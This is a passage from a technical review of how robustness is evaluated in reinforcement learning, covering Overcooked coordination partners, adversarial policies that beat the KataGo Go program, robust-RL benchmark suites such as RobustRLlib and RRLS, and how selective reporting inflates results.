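| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

COLE ranked first and HSP fourth when their partners were self-play agents, but they swapped places when their partners were people. In the other kitchen, Coordination Ring, the rankings obtained with ZSC-Eval's partners and with the imitators each had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, compared with 0.70 for self-play agents.

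The evidence is encouraging but limited. Self-play came last with every kind of partner, so only the order of the other four methods is informative. A random ordering of those four would exactly match the human ranking one time in 24, and would have a correlation of at least 0.90 with it one time in six. Testing more methods in more kitchens would strengthen the comparison.

Test partners can also resemble the partners used in training. HSP trains with partners made from event-based rewards, much like ZSC-Eval's test partners. It came first in 13 of 27 comparisons on the full benchmark, and this similarity may have helped. HSP also came first with people in Counter Circuit, so the similarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Self-play test partners have the same problem, because Wang and colleagues found that groups trained with different seeds behaved much like the groups used in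 training. An evaluator can check whether similarity affects the results by adding test partners made by a method that none of the competitors used in training.

Human partners avoid this overlap, but a small sample can miss rare behavior. If 1% of people have a habit that an agent can't handle, a study with 145 people has a 23% chance of including none of them, and one with 73 people has a 48% chance. Knott and colleagues found in early trials that differences between people made results too noisy to interpret without a very large sample. Recruitment can also narrow the sample, as in Wang and colleagues' study, whose participants were aged 18 to 35 and came through a university platform.

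Training a partner to make the team fail, as researchers do with opponents, is a poor way to find these rare cases. In Overcooked, such a partner could block the serving counter so that no agent could score.

### New partners in new kitchens

Researchers often test new partners in a few familiar kitchen layouts, for different reasons. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a kitchen with tomatoes as well as onions because the five original layouts allow only one recipe, so a cook never has to work out which soup its partner is making. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) chose three layouts on the grounds that high scores require cooperation. Wang and colleagues found little difference between methods on two of these, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. Even self-play did well there, so a layout can require cooperation without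 requiring much adjustment to an unfamiliar partner.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied partners and layouts together in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, CECP, first trains a group of partners on many generated kitchens, then trains a new agent with that group. They tested it in cross-play on the five original layouts and 100 generated ones, none of which CECP had trained on. CECP had the best average on both sets. Methods trained on a single layout failed on the generated ones.

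In cross-play, however, a CECP agent plays with other CECP agents, which may be easier to work with than the partners a rival faces. Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play with agents from six methods, which is a fairer comparison because every method faced the same group. CECP again scored highest, although four of its five rivals had trained on the two kitchens used and CECP had not. The people did not play in the generated kitchens, so the evidence for those comes only from artificial partners.

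Language models may reduce the need to train with many partners. Chirra and colleagues asked coding agents to write cooking policies as programs and improve them using only self-play. When paired, policies from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged 137 to 211 points on the six Overcooked V2 layouts, far above the ordinary self-play agents. Runs of the same model have the same knowledge and could make the same arbitrary choices, but these policies also worked on newly designed layouts and with policies written by other model families.

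To test agents with unfamiliar partners, the researchers used the card game Hanabi and chose only bots that had learned from human games or followed human players' conventions. They argue that a varied set of new partners may not resemble the partners an agent will meet in use.

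## Go: testing the strongest available program

An opponent trained to beat a particular agent is a fairer test than a partner trained to make its team fail, because every opponent in a competitive game tries to win. The evaluator still has to choose which agent to attack, and studies of Go show how much that choice matters. Researchers beat several versions of the best public Go program, and beating each new version addressed an objection to an earlier result.

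In 2020, Gleave and colleagues had already trained such opponents to beat simulated humanoids in two-player contests. But those humanoids played below human level, so they may have lost because they were weak. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore attacked KataGo, expecting it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo plays far better than any human, and it learned through self-play, which might be expected to remove obvious weaknesses in a competitive game.

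### How search makes KataGo stronger

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player may also pass, and the game normally ends when both players pass in a row. Given a position, KataGo's neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo can choose a move directly from those probabilities, which is called playing without search.

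The program normally looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. It follows a promising line of moves to a new position, evaluates that position with the network, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a "visit". Search makes the program stronger because it can correct the network's initial evaluation, for example when a move that looks good allows a strong reply.

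Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength on the Elo scale, where the probability that player A beats player B depends on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional. Above 128 visits per move it is superhuman, and at 512 visits its estimated rating is over 600 points higher than the best human's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. A report that KataGo lost is therefore hard to interpret without the number of visits.

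### Training an opponent against one frozen program

The researchers froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It played against the frozen KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required being able to run the network on any position, but not access to its weights.

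The adversary began with a random network, which would lose almost every game against a strong opponent. The researchers therefore started it against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose. For the second adversary, they also gradually increased KataGo's search.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" reports the computation used to train the adversary as well as its win rate against KataGo. Anyone with enough computation could train a better Go player than KataGo, but that would not reveal a specific weakness. The researchers wanted an opponent that beat KataGo but lost to players KataGo could easily beat.

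### Two objections to the first result

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, then passing too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won three, but its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its final move in every game.

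When the first version of the paper appeared in 2022, some Go players objected to the scoring rules. Human players usually agree on which stones can't be saved and remove them before counting. The researchers used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can score automatically but which leave many such stones on the board. Under human rules, KataGo would have won the published examples. One commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* argued that KataGo was playing as its human users would want.

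One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo receives the rules as an input and had trained under the rules used in the test. The same argument came up in a Reddit thread started by xutw21. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, suspected that the attack exploited the researchers' interpretation of the rules. Adam Gleave, one of the authors, answered that KataGo's own code had scored the games. Pelrine came to think that the attack involved more than a rules exploit, and he later became a co-author.

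The other objection was that people rarely use KataGo with so little search. An early abstract, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 50% when KataGo had enough search to be "near-superhuman". David Wu, KataGo's creator, criticized that description in the Reddit thread, saying that 64 visits might be just enough for superhuman play in familiar positions, but the positions in these games were very unfamiliar. In serious matches, programs typically use millions or tens of millions of visits per move. Gleave agreed that the criticism about search was fair.

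The final paper supports this objection. The first adversary, which had trained only against KataGo without search, won 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits. A slower method that predicted KataGo's replies more accurately raised this to 88%, but even with that method the adversary won only 8% at 16 visits. The first result exposed a weakness in the network that a small amount of search corrected.

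### A defended program and a second adversary

The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version.

Beating the defended version would mean less if the defence had made it a much weaker player. To check, the researchers played it against the original. It won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits, and they described the two as about equally strong. An equally strong player would win fewer than 469 or more than 531 games only about 5% of the time, so the defended version was probably slightly weaker. The difference is about 30 Elo points, which is tiny compared with KataGo's lead over humans.

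The defence also created a new weakness, because the defended program had to make a harmful move in positions where the best move is to pass. In a side experiment, another adversary learned to exploit this weakness, but it lost to the original KataGo. A win against the defended version alone might therefore reveal only a flaw in the defence.

The researchers trained their main second adversary against the defended version, then tested it with the defence on and off. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

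| KataGo version | Adversary's win rate | Objection answered | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no search (first adversary) | 99.9% | Earlier victims played below human level | Do the rules or the lack of search explain it? |
| Defended, no search | 100% | The adversary wins only through early passes | Would search prevent it? |
| Defended, 4,096 visits | 95.7% | KataGo had too little search | Did the defence create the weakness? |
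| Original, 4,096 visits | 97.3% | The defence created the weakness | Would much more search help? |
| Original, 10 million visits | 72% | Serious matches use far more search | Would retraining help? |

The second adversary won by capturing a large group of stones that KataGo had wrongly judged safe. This strategy does not depend on early passes or unusual scoring. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought it answered the objection about technicalities.

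The win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads at once, which tends to weaken play slightly for a given number of visits. Even so, this version was far stronger than any human. A search of this size takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

More search did help. An expert on the team took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had learned to set traps that took longer to play out. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

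### What ordinary opponents would have missed

The second adversary is a weak Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server. It may have played somewhat worse there because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. The researchers doubted that a better model of humans would have helped much, since the adversary also struggled against some other versions of KataGo.

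An evaluator who picked only highly rated opponents would have missed this adversary, and with it KataGo's vulnerability. The adversary's 95.7% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits implies that it is about 540 Elo points stronger, yet human beginners can beat it. Under the Elo model, a player who beats a strong opponent should also beat weaker ones, which is not true of this adversary.

Many professionals and amateurs have practised with KataGo since it appeared in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before. Players had found other weaknesses in similar programs. Wu pointed to a complex opening that several of these programs misjudged, and KataGo avoided the mistake only because Wu had added training examples by hand.

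Simple scripted opponents found some weaknesses but missed the most serious one. One script that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the original KataGo without search. An older version of KataGo lost every game to this script and to another that played at random. But none of the scripts did well against KataGo with at least four visits or against the defended version. Such scripts are worth running because they take almost no resources, but beating them is weak evidence of how an agent would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

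The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the second adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These figures probably understate their vulnerability, since the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves. Pelrine learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. *Human games*, on the project's website, reports that Pelrine also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

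### Why a strong agent makes one failure more informative

As with the winning StarCraft teams, KataGo's failures are easier to interpret because it is strong. It was far better than any human, so its repeated defeats show that very strong play does not guarantee robustness. They do not show that every strong agent is fragile, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

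A weak agent can also resist an attack by accident. During training, the second adversary became better at beating recent versions of KataGo but worse at beating a very early one. The team's expert suspected that the early version did not understand the danger any better than the recent ones. It seemed to make many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

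The adversary's win rate, like any result of a search for failures, does not estimate how often KataGo fails in normal use. If one opponent in 10,000 used the adversary's strategy and won 95.7% of the time, KataGo would lose only about one extra game in 10,000. Nobody knows the real proportion of such opponents, and it can change. After the researchers published the strategy, other people used it to beat several top programs.

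### Old attackers against new defences

In the Reddit thread, Wu asked whether training KataGo on the adversary's positions would give it broad protection or leave it open to a slightly different attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences.

The first defense was Wu's. Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its training games from positions that arise during the attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which the defender learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. For the third, the researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's original type was causing the weakness.

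The table includes an earlier test of the first defence by Wang and colleagues. Unlike the "old" attackers, the "new" ones had trained against the defended program, although most of them began as copies of older attackers.

| Defended program | Old attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 |
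| Nine-round defender | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The May 2024 test is the clearest comparison because the old and new attackers faced the same program with the same number of visits. The old attacker had won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version, but only 3% after Wu added positions from the attacker's games to the training data. Another attacker, which exploited a different weakness, fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. The researchers then trained a new attacker for another 293 processor-days, and it won 75% of games. An evaluator who tested only the two earlier attackers would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

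The transformer result suggests that the type of network did not cause the vulnerability. The transformer program was weaker than KataGo, but at high visit counts it was about as strong as top human players. It became more vulnerable to the original adversary as its general play improved during training.

Tseng and colleagues also tested the defended programs at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo beat the nine-round defender in 66% of games, so the defence had weakened the program somewhat, but the defender was still clearly superhuman. Undefended KataGo's win rate was higher than the new attacker's 59%, so a win rate alone cannot show whether a player is stronger or is exploiting a weakness. The attacker's wins are evidence of a weakness because it used only 600 visits and won through mistakes by the defender that a human amateur would almost always avoid.

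### When a failed attack is informative

Newly trained attackers can also miss a defender's weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues trained two more against the nine-round defender, and these won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The attacker from the ninth round won 59% at 4,096 visits, so testing with only the two new attackers would have wrongly suggested that search made the defender safe. The same training method produced both good and poor attackers, depending partly on where training started and which opponents it used.

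An adversary's lack of progress during training is also weak evidence that its target is safe. The original version of the second adversary improved little for several hundred processor-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo when KataGo used a lot of search.

One of the measures of robustness that Tseng and colleagues propose helps explain why successful and failed attacks are not equally informative. In simplified form, it is the least computation that any method needs to train an opponent that wins at least a share $w$ of games:

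$$C_w(\pi) = \min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} \left\{ \text{training cost of } \pi_{\text{adv}} : P(\pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi) \geq w \right\}$$

The opponent may use no more computation per move than the agent under test. A successful attack within this limit shows that $C_w$ is no higher than the amount of computation the attack used. A failed attack does not show that $C_w$ is higher than this amount, because another method might have succeeded with the same computation or less. Evaluators who report a failed attack should therefore say whether the attacker trained against the defended agent, how long it trained, and how much search each side used.

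Stating an attacker's computation as a share of the defender's can also mislead. One of the attackers that succeeded at 512 visits used about 5% of the computation that went into the nine-round defender, but that total includes KataGo's original training and the computation used for the earlier attackers. The defender's own additional training took only 282 processor-days, about a fifth as many as this attacker needed.

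Later defences need the same check. Tseng and colleagues describe a 2024 study of a network that combines KataGo's usual design with a transformer. The network was more robust on a set of positions from the original attack, though still vulnerable. Those positions came from an old attacker, so the improvement does not show how the network would do against a new one.

The compute needed to train attackers limits how often evaluators can repeat such tests. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 processor-days, 18 times as many as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an approach that uses less compute by searching for situations in which an agent plays badly instead of training an opponent. Evaluators could repeat a quick search of this kind after every change to a defence, but if it found nothing, they would still need to train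 an attacker before concluding that the defence had worked.

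## Shared benchmark suites with fixed tasks and perturbations

Each new defence in Go has to be tested against a newly trained attacker, so no fixed set of opponents stays adequate for long. Changes in weight, friction, sensor noise or delay are easier to specify in advance, and several research groups have done so in published suites, which are software packages containing tasks, perturbations and reference agents. If everyone ran the same suite in the same way, nobody could pick environments that favour their own method. The five suites below only partly prevent this, and their designers' choices affect which method ranks first.

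### What the five suites fix

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) sets ranges for the mass, friction and other properties of six simulated robots. Robust-Gymnasium (Gu and colleagues) is designed for breadth, while *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) mainly covers attacks on observations and defences against them. RobustRLlib (Chen and colleagues) is built around a library of algorithms. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single activity, piano playing by simulated robot hands.

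| Suite | Tasks and stated reason | Reference agents | Perturbations | Seeds | Episodes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRLS (2024) | Six robots, with ranges from earlier papers, to make results comparable | TD3, domain randomization, RARL, NR-MDP, M2TD3 | Up to three physical properties at once, or outside forces | 10 | 5 per seed and setting | TD3 = 0, M2TD3 = 1 |
| Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | Over 60 tasks in 11 groups, for wide coverage | Ten, including PPO, SAC, ATLA and MAPPO | Observations, rewards, actions, environment | 3, or 5 for teams | 10 for most agents | Return |
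| RoAd-RL (June 2026) | A moon lander and highway driving, to expose different weaknesses | DQN, PPO, SAC | Three attacks on observations, at four strengths | 3 | 40 per seed and strength | Return across strengths, divided by the normal return |
| RobustRLlib (October 2026) | 14 tasks, mostly movement, handling objects, navigation and driving, to map what methods can do | 6 standard, 17 robust | 273 settings | 5 | 20 per seed and setting | 0 to 100 between fixed reference returns |
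| OmniPiano (November 2026) | 216 robustness settings in piano playing, which demands precise timing and coordination | PPO, SAC and three robust methods | Observations, actions, rewards, gravity, friction, hand position | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Reward |

Some suites fix much more of the test than others. RRLS includes a function that turns each range into an evenly spaced grid of test environments, so two groups that use the default grid for a robot will test the same settings. Robust-Gymnasium lets the user choose the task, what to disturb, how strongly and how often, and whether the agent also trains with the disturbance. Gu and colleagues themselves tested one robust method, OMPO, on robots whose gravity, wind or body shape kept changing, and three others on opening a door and lifting an object. Because the tasks differed, the results cannot show whether OMPO is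 more robust than the other three.

### RobustRLlib: one test for 20 algorithms

RobustRLlib has the most complete common protocol of the five. Its 23 algorithms include online methods, which learn by acting in a simulator, and offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Two more methods must also keep a quantity, such as strain on a robot's joints, within a set limit. The main comparison covers 14 robust methods and the 6 standard ones. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with its usual procedure, froze the resulting policies and ran them all in the same settings.

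The episodes are paired, meaning that all policies face the same random draws. This makes differences between policies easier to detect. If two policies' scores in an episode are $X$ and $Y$, with standard deviations $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ and correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y$$

With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, which is as good as running twice as many episodes. It does not reduce the variation between training runs.

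The 273 settings come from three grids. The largest has 220 settings, each of which changes one thing, such as gravity, at one of four levels. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% and the strongest by 40%. A second grid of 44 settings adds noise, attacks and delays, and the remaining nine include tests that combine several perturbations. A frozen policy no longer learns from rewards, so Chen and colleagues disturb rewards during training and then test the policy in normal conditions.

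### What is behind the robust methods' lead

The robust methods' lead falls from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest. A floor effect may explain part of this drop, but the make-up of the two groups also matters.

Much of the lead may come from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. The three offline methods that generate imagined futures with a learned model scored 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm, but only 2.5 points above IQL, the strong offline algorithm they all build on. The 95% interval for that 2.5-point gain runs from −0.3 to 4.9, so the true gain may be zero. The two main types of online methods had clearer gains over their own base algorithms, of 5.5 and 6.6 points.

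The two groups also differ in their share of online methods, which make up 6 of the 14 robust algorithms and 2 of the 6 standard ones. If every online method scored 70, every offline method scored 50, and robust training had no effect, the robust group would average 58.6 and the standard group 56.7. The 1.9-point lead would come entirely from the robust group's larger share of online methods. Comparing online and offline methods separately would remove this problem.

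DR-SAC, one of the robust methods, trains SAC while randomly varying the simulator's physical properties. For the three walking and running robots, it varied them by up to 10%, exactly the range of the mildest test. This overlap can explain only a little of the shrinking lead, because if all 14 methods count equally, DR-SAC's own lead would have to fall by about 73 points to produce the whole 5.2-point decline.

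The levels do not always increase in severity. In one maze task, they are different attacks on the agent's actions, with no natural order. Pushing against the agent's chosen action is the mildest level for online methods and the strongest for offline ones. A trend across the four levels is easier to interpret for gravity, where each level is a larger change than the last.

### Testing beyond a method's own target

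Chen and colleagues label each method with the type of perturbation it was meant to handle, then compare the methods on all types. They conclude that the label does not reliably predict where a method does best. DR-SAC, which targets changes in dynamics, led the online methods when dynamics changed, but also when there were delays. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that alters its observations, led on both altered observations and altered actions. Among offline methods, the best method varied with the type of perturbation.

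Both leading online methods won on the targets their labels named, but the labels did not indicate the methods' other strengths. None of the 17 robust methods targets delays or altered actions. If researchers had tested each method only on the problem it was designed for, an engineer worried about delays would have had no reason to try DR-SAC.

Testing a method only against the kind of disturbance it was trained to resist can also hide harm. NR-MDP trains against an adversary that interferes with the agent's actions. When Zouitine and colleagues changed the robots' mass and friction instead, NR-MDP averaged −0.58 on a scale where TD3, an ordinary algorithm, scores 0, and it did better than TD3 on only one of the five robots. A study that disturbed only the actions could have recommended NR-MDP without revealing this weakness.

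Testing a method only on the kind of perturbation it was designed for also tends to favour it over its rivals. In Robust-Gymnasium's door task, the door's distance and the height of its handle change together. RSC, which did best on this task, trains agents to ignore such misleading correlations. The result is evidence that this training works as intended, but not that RSC is more robust in general than ATLA, which was designed for altered observations.

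The finding about labels has a narrow basis, since nearly all of its 44 settings use Hopper. Chen and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on the task and the exact perturbation, so DR-SAC might not rank first under delays on another robot.

Chen and colleagues also tested their strongest online and offline methods on Hopper and on a robot arm that pushes an object, with several perturbations applied at once. Both methods fell below half of their normal scores, and the combined perturbations lowered scores more than any single one did.

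### When the defence does more damage than the attack

The defences in RoAd-RL process each observation before it reaches the policy. Smoothing averages the last three observations, feature squeezing rounds the values, outlier clipping limits unusual values, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it classified as clean. The table shows some of the scores, where 1 is the agent's normal performance without a defence. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method from the StarCraft tests, and PGD applies the same idea in ten smaller steps.

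| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

On the lander task, agents performed worse with feature squeezing, outlier clipping or the detector than under the attack alone. On the highway task, PGD did not harm SAC, but the detector cut SAC's score by 83%. The detector may be flagging the normal results of a sharp manoeuvre as an attack and leaving the policy to act on old information.

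Smoothing recovered part of the score lost on the lander but nearly halved SAC's score on the highway, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance". The highway result is enough to show that the defence is not safe to use everywhere, but two environments are too few to show how often it helps or why it failed there. Mohan and colleagues chose the lander as a small task with sensitive dynamics and the highway as a more structured one. The tasks also differ in their rewards and in the number of features the agent observes, and any of these differences could explain the failure.

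The suite's 192 combinations also include only six trained agents, one for each algorithm in each environment, so the three seeds appear to vary the test episodes and not the training. The attacks target the policy without accounting for the defence. As in Go, a defence that survives an old attack may fail against one adapted to that defence.

PPO's results on the lander show why the normal score matters. With no defence, PPO scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, as if the attacks had helped. Mohan and colleagues warn against mistaking this for robustness, because the agent was barely better than random. When the normal return is close to zero, dividing by it makes a small change look large.

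On the highway, PPO scored 1.000 with every combination of attack and defence in the published table, including those with the detector that severely damaged SAC's performance. The most likely explanation is that PPO had learned to drive in a way that hardly depends on its observations, much like the StarCraft teams that could win nearly blind. Replacing its observations with random numbers would show whether this is true.

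### How reference returns act as weights

Before averaging over tasks, an evaluator has to put their returns on a common scale. If two methods' returns on task $k$ differ by $\Delta R_k$, RobustRLlib's reference returns give a difference in their average scores over $K$ tasks of

$$\Delta S = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{100\,\Delta R_k}{R_{\max,k} - R_{\min,k}}$$

A given improvement in return adds more to a method's score when the two reference returns are closer together. For a lunar-landing task, Chen and colleagues used IQL's normal return of 136.9 as the upper reference and −213.9 as the lower one. In RoAd-RL, a SAC agent averaged 286.0 during its best stretch of training on an earlier version of this task. If 286.0 were the upper reference, an improvement of 35 in return would add 7 points to a method's score on the task instead of 10.

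Fixed references at least keep old results comparable when researchers add new methods. RRLS instead sets its scale by the performance of two trained algorithms:

$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\left| v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}} \right|}$$

Here $v$ is the method's return, and M2TD3 is a version of TD3 trained against the worst physical properties its adversary can find. Like Li and colleagues' measure of change, the score becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as happened with a humanoid robot that has to stand up. In the worst-case test, TD3's score varied between seeds by 2.27 units and M2TD3's by 3.32, although the difference between their averages is 1 by definition. If these figures are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3, so the difference that defines the score's unit is indistinguishable from zero.

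The instability also affects the overall scores. NR-MDP's average worst-case score across five robots was −0.58. It scored −2.22 on the humanoid and between −0.31 and −0.04 on the other four, so the humanoid, the task with the least reliable scale, accounts for about three-quarters of the deficit.

### Averaging over settings or over tasks

Even with a sound scale, which agent wins can depend on how the evaluator averages the scores. Suppose a suite has ten perturbation settings for task A and two for task B.

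| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score on task A (ten settings) | 60 | 50 |
| Score on task B (two settings) | 40 | 65 |
| Average over settings | 56.7 | 52.5 |
| Average over tasks | 50 | 57.5 |

X wins if we average over settings, which gives task A five-sixths of the weight, but Y wins if we average over tasks, which gives it half. If task A has weight $w$, X scores $40 + 20w$ and Y scores $65 - 15w$, so X wins when $w$ is above about 0.71. Both averages are valid, but the number of settings per task often reflects how easy the settings were to program, which is a poor reason to give a task more weight.

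Chen and colleagues average results over the settings for each property, then over the properties within each task, and then over the tasks. This gives three walking and running robots 50% of the weight. A direct average over all 110 online settings would give them 65%, because they account for 72 of those settings, and equal weight for each of the four kinds of task would give them 25%. Algorithms such as SAC, which reuse old experience, generally did better on these robots, while those such as PPO did better at a maze and at car racing. So giving the robots more weight tends to favour methods built on SAC.

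The choice between average and worst-case scores also matters. In RRLS, M2TD3 had the best worst-case score, at 1.0 against 0.52 for domain randomization, but domain randomization had the higher average over all settings, at 1.68 against 1.0. Each method did best on the measure it was designed to improve, so reporting only one measure could make either method look better.

### The freedom that remains

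The larger a suite is, the more subsets of tasks a researcher can choose from. With 60 tasks, there are 34,220 ways to pick three. The suites' designers also used only part of what they built. Zouitine and colleagues reported results for five of their six robots and only for the widest set of ranges, and Xu and colleagues tested robustness on two piano pieces. Running a full suite takes a lot of computing, so such choices are reasonable, but the results will not be comparable with those of a later study that picks a different part of the same suite.

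Perturbation sizes vary greatly too. RobustRLlib's largest grid changes Hopper's physical properties by at most 40%, while RRLS varies Hopper's friction from 0.1 to 3 times its normal value. In its two harder sets, RRLS also lists a range of 0.1 to 3.0 for the mass of Hopper's torso, which excludes the normal mass of 3.53. "Robust on Hopper" therefore means different things in the two suites. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of disturbance can significantly affect how algorithms compare.

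The same choice affects conclusions about which perturbations are most dangerous. In OmniPiano, changes to actions and hand position hurt PPO the most, while gravity and friction mattered less. Chen and colleagues found that changes in dynamics did the most damage in their combined tests. But for the robot arm, they varied joint resistance from a fiftieth to 1,800 times its normal value, while the sensor noise was only an eighth of each reading's usual variation. Neither study shows that any type of perturbation is inherently worse than another.

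Benchmark designers can also give a method an advantage without meaning to. The physical ranges in RRLS come from the paper that introduced M2TD3, the method with the best worst-case score. Using published ranges is sensible, but testing on a second set from an unrelated source would show whether M2TD3's lead depends on the original ranges.

Finally, a common test does not ensure equal training. In RobustRLlib, ordinary PPO uses the same learning settings on every task, while RARL-PPO, which trains against an adversary, has its own settings for several tasks. On two of those tasks, its settings include an exploration bonus that ordinary PPO does not get. ATLA-SA-PPO trained for about 5 million steps and PPO for 2 million, following the paper that introduced ATLA, so longer training may explain part of ATLA-SA-PPO's lead over PPO. And because the 220 test settings are public, later researchers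 can tune their methods to them, as with any published suite.

### A shared test or one built for a particular use

The designers' case for standardization is strongest for comparing training methods. When each paper uses its own tasks, attacks and code, a difference in results between two papers may come from any of them. A shared suite holds these constant and saves researchers from reimplementing competing methods, which they might do badly. Mohan and colleagues point to image classification, where shared tools made claims about robustness easier to reproduce. Xu and colleagues add that varying one factor at a time within a single task makes it easier to trace a result to its cause.

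An engineer deploying one robot needs a different test. Delays cut Hopper's score by about two-thirds, because a late action makes it fall over. For the robot arm, the largest loss after changes in dynamics came from moving the goal. An average over both tasks would not show the engineer which problem to fix, and an average over 14 tasks would be even less useful.

RobustRLlib shows how to fit a test to a real machine. Chen and colleagues took the delay and the error in their battery-inserting robot's movements from hardware logs. They set the second of their four levels to the measured delay of 83 milliseconds, so the first level is easier than real operation, and the third and fourth show how much margin the policy has. Without the logs, an evaluator might have treated the first level as realistic.

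A test for a specific use also has to measure the failure that matters in that use. On a simulated humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when their actions arrived late. A developer could use a suite to narrow 20 methods down to three or four, but should choose among those by testing them with delays, loads and surfaces measured where the robot will work.

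## Reporting rules that limit cherry-picking

A shared suite fixes the tasks, but researchers can still decide which of them to report. If they decide after seeing the results, a new method can appear better when it isn't. Some reporting rules prevent this selection, while others only make it visible to readers.

### How picking maps creates a gain

Suppose researchers compare a new method with a baseline on twelve maps. The methods are equally good on every map, but luck in training and testing gives each measured difference a standard error of 5 points. The researchers report only the three maps on which the new method did best.

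If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the three largest of twelve are on average 1.63, 1.12 and 0.79 standard errors above zero. The expected gain in points is therefore

$$5 \times \frac{1.63 + 1.12 + 0.79}{3} \approx 5.9$$

A reader who doesn't know about the other nine maps would calculate a standard error of $5/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.9$ for this average, so the false gain would look statistically significant about half the time.

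Running more seeds shrinks the bias but never removes it, and halving the standard error takes four times as many seeds. Rerunning the three chosen maps on new seeds removes the bias, just as fresh episodes do for teams that pass a threshold by luck. However, the new result applies only to those three maps. The table adds a second case, in which the true differences vary between maps with a standard deviation of 4 points but average zero over all possible maps.

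| Seeds per map | No true differences: reported gain | No true differences: fresh run | Differences vary: reported gain | Differences vary: fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 5.9 | 0 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 times as many | 2.9 | 0 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 16 times as many | 1.5 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

In the second case, the fresh run measures a real advantage on the chosen maps. Extra seeds make that advantage larger because they help the researchers find the maps that truly suit their method. Only the results from all twelve maps would show that the method is no better overall.

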